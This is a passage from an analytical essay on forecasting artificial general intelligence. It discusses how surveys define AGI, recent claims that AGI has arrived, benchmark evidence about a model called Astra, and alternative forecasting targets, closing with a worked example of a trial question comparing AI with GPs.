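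Experts can mix up these stages too. Sarma and colleagues describe the full automation forecast as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey asked only when machines "could be built". The 2116 date is therefore a forecast of the first stage, feasibility. If respondents are right, machines would actually take over every job later than that, if they ever do. The error may have come from the drafting, since language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, which human researchers then checked and revised.

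The RAND report defines AGI mainly as AI that performs *most* economically valuable work at or above human level, but the main survey date it quotes, 2047, is for *every* task. Sarma and colleagues say that the two definitions are related but not identical. A reader who remembers only "AGI, 2047" will probably have too late a date for the report's own definition.

### Disagreement about the same event

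Clearer definitions would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people still disagree substantially when they use the same definition and have the same information. They say that people with similar training, working in the same organisations, often reach very different conclusions.

The AI Impacts survey supports this. In Adamczewski's tables, people who had read the same definition of high-level machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to have a 50% chance of arriving. The middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years, or 2030 to 2073. Some of that spread may come from different ideas of what "every task" includes, so it's better to look at a question with less room for interpretation.

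In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would reach an 80% horizon of at least eight hours on METR's software tasks. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey began, so reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 doublings. Counting to the middle of each year, the superforecasters' answer implies that horizons would double roughly every 11 months, the experts' every 21 months, and the public's every four and a half years.

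All three groups agreed much more closely about the near future. They expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be between 3 and 3.5 hours, which implies a doubling time of about seven or eight months. The experts therefore seem to have expected rapid growth to continue until the end of the year and then slow sharply. Or they may have answered the two questions separately, without checking that their answers were consistent. METR added Mythos on May 8, while the survey was still open, and its horizon of about four hours already exceeded all three groups' forecasts for December.

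The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the AI Futures Project disagree even more. The project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is roughly what the institute means by AGI, would arrive before 2028. The institute's experts gave a median of 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. The project made its forecast about six months later, after METR's report on the speed-up at Anthropic, and some of the experts might have changed their minds too. But this one report probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 20 years.

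Sarma and colleagues trace disagreements of this kind to whether current methods can produce the necessary abilities, how quickly capable AI would improve further, and how quickly society would change in response. The second issue is especially important to the AI Futures Project's forecast. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and can quickly build better AI, automating the rest of white-collar work might take only months more, but it could take decades if the AI has to wait for slow experiments, new data centres and experience of each profession. Mowshowitz shares many of the project's concerns but thinks the superhuman researcher probably won't arrive in 2027.

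## Has human-level AI already been reached?

AI has reached human level by some definitions, and by one of them it did so years ago. Nobody has shown that it meets the stricter ones, such as outperforming people at most paid work. Some of the best-known people to announce AGI in 2026 gave no definition or accepted one that is easy to meet, but others made an argument that deserves an answer.

### General because it has language

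In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford published an essay saying that AGI had arrived. According to Musser, they pointed out that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Developers train a language model on one narrow task, predicting the next word, much as they train a chess engine on chess. But to continue the sentence "she left the ice cream in the sun, and an hour later it had", a model needs information about ice cream as well as grammar. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it also gains a much broader ability.

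Language doesn't work this way in people. Some people with brain damage can't speak or understand words but can still play chess, do mathematics and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can use other programs where they are weak. Even so, mastering language didn't give them every other ability. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing but zero for storing new memories.

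Agüera y Arcas also considers only breadth. On his account, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A machine could therefore count as AGI and still be worse than most adults at nearly everything, which isn't what most people mean by human-level AI.

### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that language models had also reached the human level. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields from philosophy to machine learning. Their argument starts from how people judge one another. We infer a colleague's general intelligence from what the colleague says and does, without inspecting their brain, and harder achievements make us more confident.

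Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the university, sets out its three tiers of evidence. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier is gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think leading models have passed the first two.

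The evidence for the lowest tier is good. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university reported a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they did the real people.

Chen and colleagues also argue that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. They point out that people have false memories, much as models make things up, and that no individual can do every cognitive task. Nor, in their view, does lacking a body rule out intelligence, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody doubted his. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

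Each of these replies is reasonable by itself, since a person can have any one of these weaknesses and still be intelligent. But a machine can have many of them at once. Hawking could hardly move, but he remembered his colleagues from one day to the next and worked on the same problems for years.

The bigger difficulty is that a machine's abilities may not go together the way people's tend to. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly learn to keep an appointments diary, but a model with the same result might not be able to. The second tier includes practical reasoning, which isn't the same as getting practical work done.

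### What Huang and Brockman claimed

In March 2026, the podcast host Lex Fridman suggested to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that an AI would count as AGI if it could run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," according to Geo News (2026). R&D World reports that he meant an agent whose app might briefly reach a value of a billion dollars as a hit and then fade. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

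That is a very low standard. If 100,000 agents each launched an app, a single hit would meet it, and we would learn almost nothing about the other 99,999. Huang's concession about Nvidia matters more, because keeping a company going for years takes practical competence, while an app can succeed by luck.

In September, Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with GPT-6 Astra, this time without defining AGI. According to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, his post cited the rapid progress of OpenAI's models over four years, but rapid progress is a reason to expect AGI soon and doesn't show that it is here. The post also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming, according to Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*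 points out that the post promotes Nvidia's products, and that Huang had recently called the term effectively meaningless.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been more specific a few months before Astra's launch. He told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there", R&D World reports. He expected AGI's abilities to be uneven, but with a minimum level high enough for it to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This definition is usable, but nobody has shown that Astra meets it. Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench's office errands doesn't support the claim that it does.

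By September, Brockman was vaguer, telling reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age. He stressed that Astra could fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called it "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term".

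The consultancy Forrester also announced AGI that autumn. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes a first stage in which AI works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". This definition doesn't require generality, so many narrow systems could meet it.

Huang and Brockman both gain commercially if people believe them. The German AI researcher Kristian Kersting said in Fortune (2025) that such companies have made big investments that "have to pay off". Their commercial interest is a good reason to ask them for a definition and evidence, but it doesn't make them wrong.

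### What doubters think is missing

Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted AGI before companies adopted the term, thinks that current systems need far too much data and computing power. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. That standard is well above the human level, and a system that needed only as much reading as a person would already be remarkable. Defenders of current systems can reply that people start life with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a model has to get everything from its training.

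Ben Goertzel, another of those researchers, has used Astra and told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. Still, a machine that does an expert's work faster than the expert sounds a lot like human-level AI, at least for the work he gave it. The Riemann proof two months later also makes it harder to say that AI in general lacks creativity, although it came from a different company's model working with a mathematician.

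Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, had drawn up for a bet in December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. They said that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two required experts, and four would stretch the most capable people alive.

| Human standard | Tasks |
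|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert |
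| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI manages eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, the bet made sense for Brundage only if he was at least 91% confident of winning.

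The first two rows contain only six tasks, so a system needs at least two from the last row. Almost no human could do that, which makes the list a poor test of whether AI has reached the *ordinary* human level. It is also a limited test of practical competence, because a system could pass without ever having kept a business running for a month. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and only the programming task involves anything like dealing with a client.

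Other doubters object to the question itself. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra is AGI because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it against. But if she is right about the definitions, nobody can say that Astra isn't AGI either.

### A model or a whole system?

The most striking evidence of Astra's generality comes from the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which kept only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. The gap in scores was large at every level of reasoning effort.

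| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better on the lowest setting with its reasoning preserved than on the highest setting without its reasoning preserved. The games were therefore well within its ability, and the standard harness seems to have tested mainly whether Astra could write good enough notes to continue from where it had stopped. The standard harness also cost more, at about $26,000 on the highest setting compared with $17,000 when reasoning was preserved.

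Which score is right depends on whether the claim is about a model or a whole system. A model alone can't play these games, since even the standard harness has to store the model's notes and pass its moves to the game. It is therefore more useful to ask how much help the surrounding software may give. If engineers write special software for every job, some of the competence is theirs. Marcus and Brundage's bet suggests a sensible limit, which allows around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work to tailor a system to each task, but not a system built for a single task.

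By that rule, 99.9% is a fair score for the system, because preserving reasoning and condensing conversations help with long work of any kind. An employer would also care about the system, since that is what they would use. But someone who claims that the *model* has human-level ability has to explain why it did so much worse when it had to rely on its own notes.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to fight and to predict patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

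With its reasoning preserved, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even once AI could solve the games. The result partly answers Bach, because Astra learned the rules of new games from less experience of them than a typical successful player needed. But the comparison doesn't count anything Astra learned in training.

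Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (October 2026) reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators think Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. Such optimisation doesn't explain the gap between these two harnesses, which differ in what Astra could remember. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums user, gleem, quotes Marcus as saying that Astra appeared to be "a genuine advance". Marcus also felt vindicated, because he had long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and Astra's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact code of its own.

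ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games cover only a small part of that. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move always has the same effect, whereas a shop manager's customers may respond differently to the same action. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

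### Checking Astra against the older tests

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society compared the public evidence with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. The tests included Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, the robot student test, Nilsson's employment test, and Marcus and Brundage's list. The comparison also covered Atari games, robots that work in many settings, driverless cars, and machines that do science by themselves.

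We can't yet judge Astra by many of these tests. For the imitation game, the AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models, though Astra would probably pass, since GPT-4.5 did. The society also had only earlier evidence for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. That requirement made sense for programs whose authors wrote every rule, but it is much less useful for language models, because their makers can't fully explain how any of their abilities arose. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says of such systems that "we do not understand why we were successful."

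The AGI Society says that Astra had not been directly evaluated on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The missing results don't show that Astra would fail, and it might do well on some of these dimensions. But people who say that AGI has arrived are asking others to assume that Astra would do well on them.

The strongest mathematical result of that month was also only partly Astra's. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra then turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. Astra's part is similar to the last task on Marcus and Brundage's list, but they require success with *arbitrary* proofs, which one example can't establish.

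### Do sceptics move the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. Deni Ellis Béchard, who wrote Scientific American's article on the subject, has a friend who argues that people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, maybe superhuman. The friend is probably right about their first impression. But they would have assumed that anything that talked so well could also do what articulate people can do, and they might have changed their minds if it had failed at a job such as running a shop.

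Dropping a test is reasonable if the test turns out to be a poor measure of the ability people cared about, as chess did. IQ tests are an even clearer example. In 2003, a program with about 960 lines of code scored above the human average on some IQ tests, although it could do nothing else. People could conclude that the program wasn't intelligent without changing what they meant by intelligence.

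The demand for practical competence is also more than 50 years old. In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American. Today's models can read Shakespeare and probably tell a joke. Sceptics who still ask whether AI can grease a car or play office politics are applying the same standard.

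The accusation is fairer against objections that don't specify a test. Walsh may well be right that an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't, but if Astra learned to do ten of them, somebody could always look for an eleventh. ARC Prize and Marcus did better by committing in advance. ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and Marcus has bet money on his ten tasks, so he can't change them.

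Enthusiasts change the standard too, usually by lowering it. Huang accepted an app that soon falls out of use, and Forrester accepted a specialist that works under supervision. Even Marcus and Brundage made their list easier for machines by removing the physical tasks, partly because they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

### What 103 researchers said

Researchers disagree about whether AGI exists. In the Cybernews poll, which ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026, 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said it did. The poll's definition required AI to match a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is close to what Chen and colleagues meant.

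The 22.3% is 23 people. The respondents weren't a random sample of the field, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 14% to 30%. According to Playtech, anyone who had published or contributed to AI papers could qualify, even if no journal had reviewed them. About 44% of respondents came from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America, where several of the leading AI companies are.

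Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Only 20 people (19.4%) said that current methods are enough to reach AGI, so at least three of those who said that AGI already exists did not say that the methods that produced it are enough. They may have answered quickly, or had a more demanding kind of AGI in mind for the second question.

Of the respondents, 52.4% thought that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. In an earlier survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Fortune reported in March 2025, more than three-quarters agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference in results may not mean that researchers have become more optimistic.

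### When a contract depended on the answer

For a time, declaring AGI would have had legal consequences. Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, Microsoft would keep special access to OpenAI's technology, and the right to use it first in products, until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would have gained some independence by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would have had a reason to dispute the declaration.

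The agreement reduced this conflict by requiring a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. It also gave Microsoft rights to models developed after AGI through 2032, so a declaration would no longer have ended its access immediately. But the panel would still have had to decide when AGI had arrived, with little help from the vague definition in OpenAI's charter.

The amendment of April 2026 then separated the companies' remaining payments from technological milestones. So when Brockman said in September, "For me personally, I do think we're there", much less money depended on whether he was right.

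## What could be forecast instead?

Forecasters who find "human-level AI" too vague have proposed other events to forecast. They chose some because the events would change the world and others because somebody could check whether they had happened, but few do well on both criteria.

One proposal is to avoid the phrase "human-level intelligence", which doesn't specify which people or tasks it refers to. The phrase also suggests that matching humans is an important threshold, but an AI that outperforms 51% of people is hardly more dangerous than one that outperforms 49%, and an AI could break into a bank's computers without being able to compose music. The phrase can also make readers think of consciousness, which people have whatever their IQ, and conclude that an AI without it is harmless.

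Dropping the phrase helps to avoid these mistakes, but it doesn't give forecasters anything to forecast.

### Transforming the economy

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then at the AI safety funder Open Philanthropy, suggested thinking about "transformative AI". He defined it roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. An AI that invented cheap fusion power might count even if it couldn't follow a film.

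The definition of transformative AI is hard to apply. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people misunderstood it, partly because of popular talk about a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of the term and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters often look for a tenfold acceleration in economic growth instead. If growth rose from 3% a year to 30%, the economy would double in under three years rather than about 23, a change that would be easy to see. But a revolution can be much harder to notice while it is happening. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that annual growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%. That growth was remarkable because it lasted for decades. A catastrophe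 could also transform the world while shrinking the economy, so a forecast of faster growth would not cover it.

### Automating science

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) proposed a more specific target, which he called a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA. PASTA is AI, whether one system or several together, that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky wanted to avoid some of the arguments about AGI, because he thought something narrower could be enough to transform the world.

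He reasons that the number of people limits how many new ideas there are, and the population grows slowly. Science could advance explosively if AI could do all the research, including research into making AI better and cheaper, because more ideas would lead to more AI researchers, who would have more ideas.

The word "all" matters because any step that still needs people would limit how much the whole process speeds up. Suppose a new drug takes four years to design and six years to test on patients. An AI that designed drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to six, so drugs would arrive only about 1.7 times as fast.

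Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first step of this reasoning. They don't think a shortage of new findings is holding science back, so producing more of them might not speed up progress much. It is also hard to check whether PASTA has been achieved, since somebody would have to show that no essential step still needed a person. AI could become dangerous well before it could do all of science, so PASTA may be too late a target for people worried about safety.

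### Naming one occupation or one danger

Narrower milestones are easier to check. The AI Futures Project's automated coder milestone, for instance, concerns only software engineers at an AI company. Others concern a single dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Sarma and colleagues point out that several leading AI companies have safety rules that call for stronger precautions when a model gains such an ability, whether or not anyone considers it AGI.

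Forecasting milestones that AI might reach within six to 24 months also lets forecasters check their accuracy, which they can't yet do for AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year, the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting social upheaval, but it is at least evidence of who follows the field well.

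### Does AGI matter as an event?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a milestone. The scientists who built the atomic bomb could be sure they had succeeded because it exploded, and it changed world politics almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to differ from the bomb in both ways. Even if everyone agreed that a system had crossed some threshold, companies would still have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity.

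They also distinguish an AI's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. An AI that invests brilliantly has no power over a pension fund until someone gives it access to the money. They therefore reject the idea that AI will become so capable that people can no longer stay in control.

They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

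- Definitions based on AI's effects describe the world as well as the system. However capable an AI is, it can't replace medical researchers if society doesn't let it experiment on people.
- Definitions based on what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands, are very hard to check.
- Definitions based on test results encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests, even if they aren't useful.

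These are good reasons not to organise every plan around one date. But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say that declaring AGI would have no implications for businesses. When they wrote this in May 2025, a declaration would have affected Microsoft's rights under its agreement with OpenAI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change is also uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that software can spread much faster than electric motors did, and that very capable AI might help people deploy it. The argument about power depends on companies choosing to keep AI under supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial incentives and regulation to make them do so, but a company that fears losing to a rival may take more risks.

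They admit they could be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself, and want early warning of it. However, an AI could meet a definition of AGI while being far from able to improve itself, or could improve itself while being far from meeting the definition. The warning would therefore have to come from a forecast specifically about AI research.

### Should researchers aim for AGI?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that having AGI as a goal lets researchers postpone deciding what a system is for and how to test it. An engineer can test a lift with the loads it will carry, but nobody can list the normal operating conditions of a machine that is supposed to do everything.

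Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that money, fashion and luck often determine which goals researchers pursue. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, while the AI industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from rules that people wrote down. Neural networks later proved far more successful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore want researchers to pursue many specific goals, share computing power more evenly among them, and consult the people who will use the results.

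Researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better, as Google DeepMind tried to do with its levels. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that people often want AGI as a goal because it gives the whole field a single vision, and that a single vision conflicts with pursuing many goals. They concede that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the problems.

They give good evidence that AI research has these problems, but much less evidence about how much the pursuit of AGI makes them worse. Researchers would still have reasons to chase high benchmark scores if nobody had ever used the term "AGI".

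AGI could also be a bad goal and still be worth forecasting, just as earthquakes are harmful but worth forecasting. But unlike earthquake forecasts, AGI forecasts can influence the event they predict. Sarma and colleagues compare them to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. Optimistic forecasts of AGI may likewise attract money and researchers and make it arrive sooner.

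*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the vagueness of AGI helps to attract this money, because nobody can show that a promise about an undefined future has failed. The paper bases this theory on public statements and documents, and doesn't measure what persuades investors. Still, a forecast with a date and a clear test makes a failed promise much harder to excuse.

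### Reasons to keep a general target

Asking about the same event repeatedly lets people compare forecasts over time. Because AI Impacts kept asking about the same event, it could show that researchers' forecasts had moved earlier. If it had chosen a new event for each survey, the forecasts might have changed only because the questions were different.

The definition has to stay the same for this purpose, and using the same term doesn't guarantee that. For example, surveys have used "high-level machine intelligence" for two different events. A narrow question works just as well if forecasters keep asking it in the same words.

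The better argument for a general target is that AI can reach a narrow milestone without the broad ability people care about, as it did with chess. Sarma and colleagues think prediction sites probably give earlier dates for AGI than surveys do partly because the sites need specific rules, which make the targets narrower and easier to meet. Developers can also train a system for any milestone forecasters name in advance.

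Forecasters could avoid some of this by having the tasks chosen at random. For example, they could ask whether AI will pass a practical trial in at least 18 of 20 occupations that an independent body picks at random in 2030. Developers couldn't prepare for just those 20. The trials would be expensive and the result imprecise, since AI that passed 18 of them might be able to do anywhere from about 68% to 99% of all occupations. But the trials would measure breadth and give the question a definite answer.

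### When will AI be as good as a doctor?

Even a question about a single occupation, such as "When will AI be as good as a doctor?", needs a lot of refining before anyone can settle it.

"Doctor" could mean a new graduate or a heart surgeon, so the forecaster first chooses a comparison group, British general practitioners (GPs) with at least five years' experience. Because GPs do many things, from examining patients to running a practice, the forecaster then picks one task, a first video consultation with an adult who has a new health problem. The AI must decide what should happen next, such as rest, a blood test or an ambulance.

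Models that do well on written cases can be much less useful when people consult them, as in the British medical trial, so the forecaster requires a trial with 4,000 real patients. Half are randomly assigned to the AI and half to a GP. The AI and the GPs get the same medical records and 15 minutes per patient. To keep patients safe, another doctor checks every decision before anyone acts on it.

The required success rate needs a margin, because two equally good groups would rarely get the same score. If GPs make acceptable decisions 90% of the time, chance could easily shift the measured difference by almost two percentage points either way. The forecaster decides that the AI passes if the trial results rule out that it is more than three points worse than the GPs. An AI exactly as good as the GPs would then pass nearly nine times out of ten.

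The forecaster requires a consultation with the AI, including computing and technical support, to cost no more than one with the GPs. Otherwise, a system that cost £1,000 a consultation could pass.

Three experienced GPs judge each decision by majority vote. They see what happened to the patient over the next three months, but don't know whether a person or the AI made the decision. A university that receives no money from the AI's developer runs the trial.

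Finally, the forecaster sets a deadline of 31 December 2030 and says how the question will be answered if nobody has run the trial by then. If the answer in that case is "no", the forecast also depends on whether someone pays for the trial and regulators allow it. With a 60% chance of a trial by the deadline and a 70% chance that the AI would pass it, the chance of "yes" is 42%. Someone who cares only about the AI's ability should ask for the chance that it would pass a trial, which is 70%.

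The finished question is:

> By 31 December 2030, will a university with no funding from the AI's developer publish a trial in which an AI, working alone, matches GPs with at least five years' experience at first video consultations? The trial must randomly assign 4,000 British adults with new health problems, half to the AI and half to GPs. The AI and the GPs must have the same records and 15 minutes per consultation, and the AI must cost no more per consultation. Three other GPs, who don't know who made each decision, must judge by majority whether it was acceptable. To count as a match, the trial's 95% confidence interval must rule out the AI's rate of acceptable decisions being more than three percentage points below the GPs' rate. If nobody publishes such a trial in time, the answer is "no".

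This question leaves out most of what doctors do, such as feeling a swollen abdomen, telling someone they are dying, or looking after the same diabetic patient for ten years. The trial would also be a poor measure of rare, dangerous mistakes, which many patients would care about more than the overall score. If GPs made such mistakes in 1% of consultations and the AI did so in 1.5%, the trial would record about 20 by GPs and 30 by the AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

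The question also replaces "when" with a single deadline. To get a range of dates, the forecaster would have to ask it again with other deadlines, such as 2028 and 2035. Even then, a student couldn't decide from the answers whether to study medicine, because that depends on how many doctors hospitals will employ in the 2040s.

### Different events for different plans

Sarma and colleagues describe planning exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. People making different plans therefore need forecasts of different events.

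Someone planning for employment needs to know when employers will want fewer workers, which may be long after AI can do the work. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* calls this delay the "diffusion gap" and defines it as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. A planner might ask when the number of employed bookkeepers will fall 20% below its 2026 level. But Sarma and colleagues warn that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up. The planner therefore also needs to forecast an earlier change, such as a sharp fall in job advertisements for bookkeepers.

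For safety, the important date is when a dangerous ability first exists, even if only inside the company that built the model. Forecasters might ask when a model with its safeguards switched off will first help beginners complete a harmless substitute for dangerous laboratory work. The median date is also too late to plan around. Sarma and colleagues advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They suggest reconsidering plans if AI by itself can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. But they don't recommend automatic responses, since AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none caused a dramatic change in policy.

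A research funder may not need a date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues recommend steady support for research whatever the timeline, because training scientists and building laboratories takes years. Dates matter more when a funder is choosing between projects. For example, before paying people to transcribe an archive by hand over ten years, a funder should ask when AI could do it accurately for a tenth of the price.

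A funder also needs to know what difference a grant would make. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a reliable test of AI medical advice will exist by 2029 without the grant, and a 60% chance with it, so the grant adds 30 percentage points. A single forecast of 45%, made without knowing whether the funder will pay, wouldn't help it decide.
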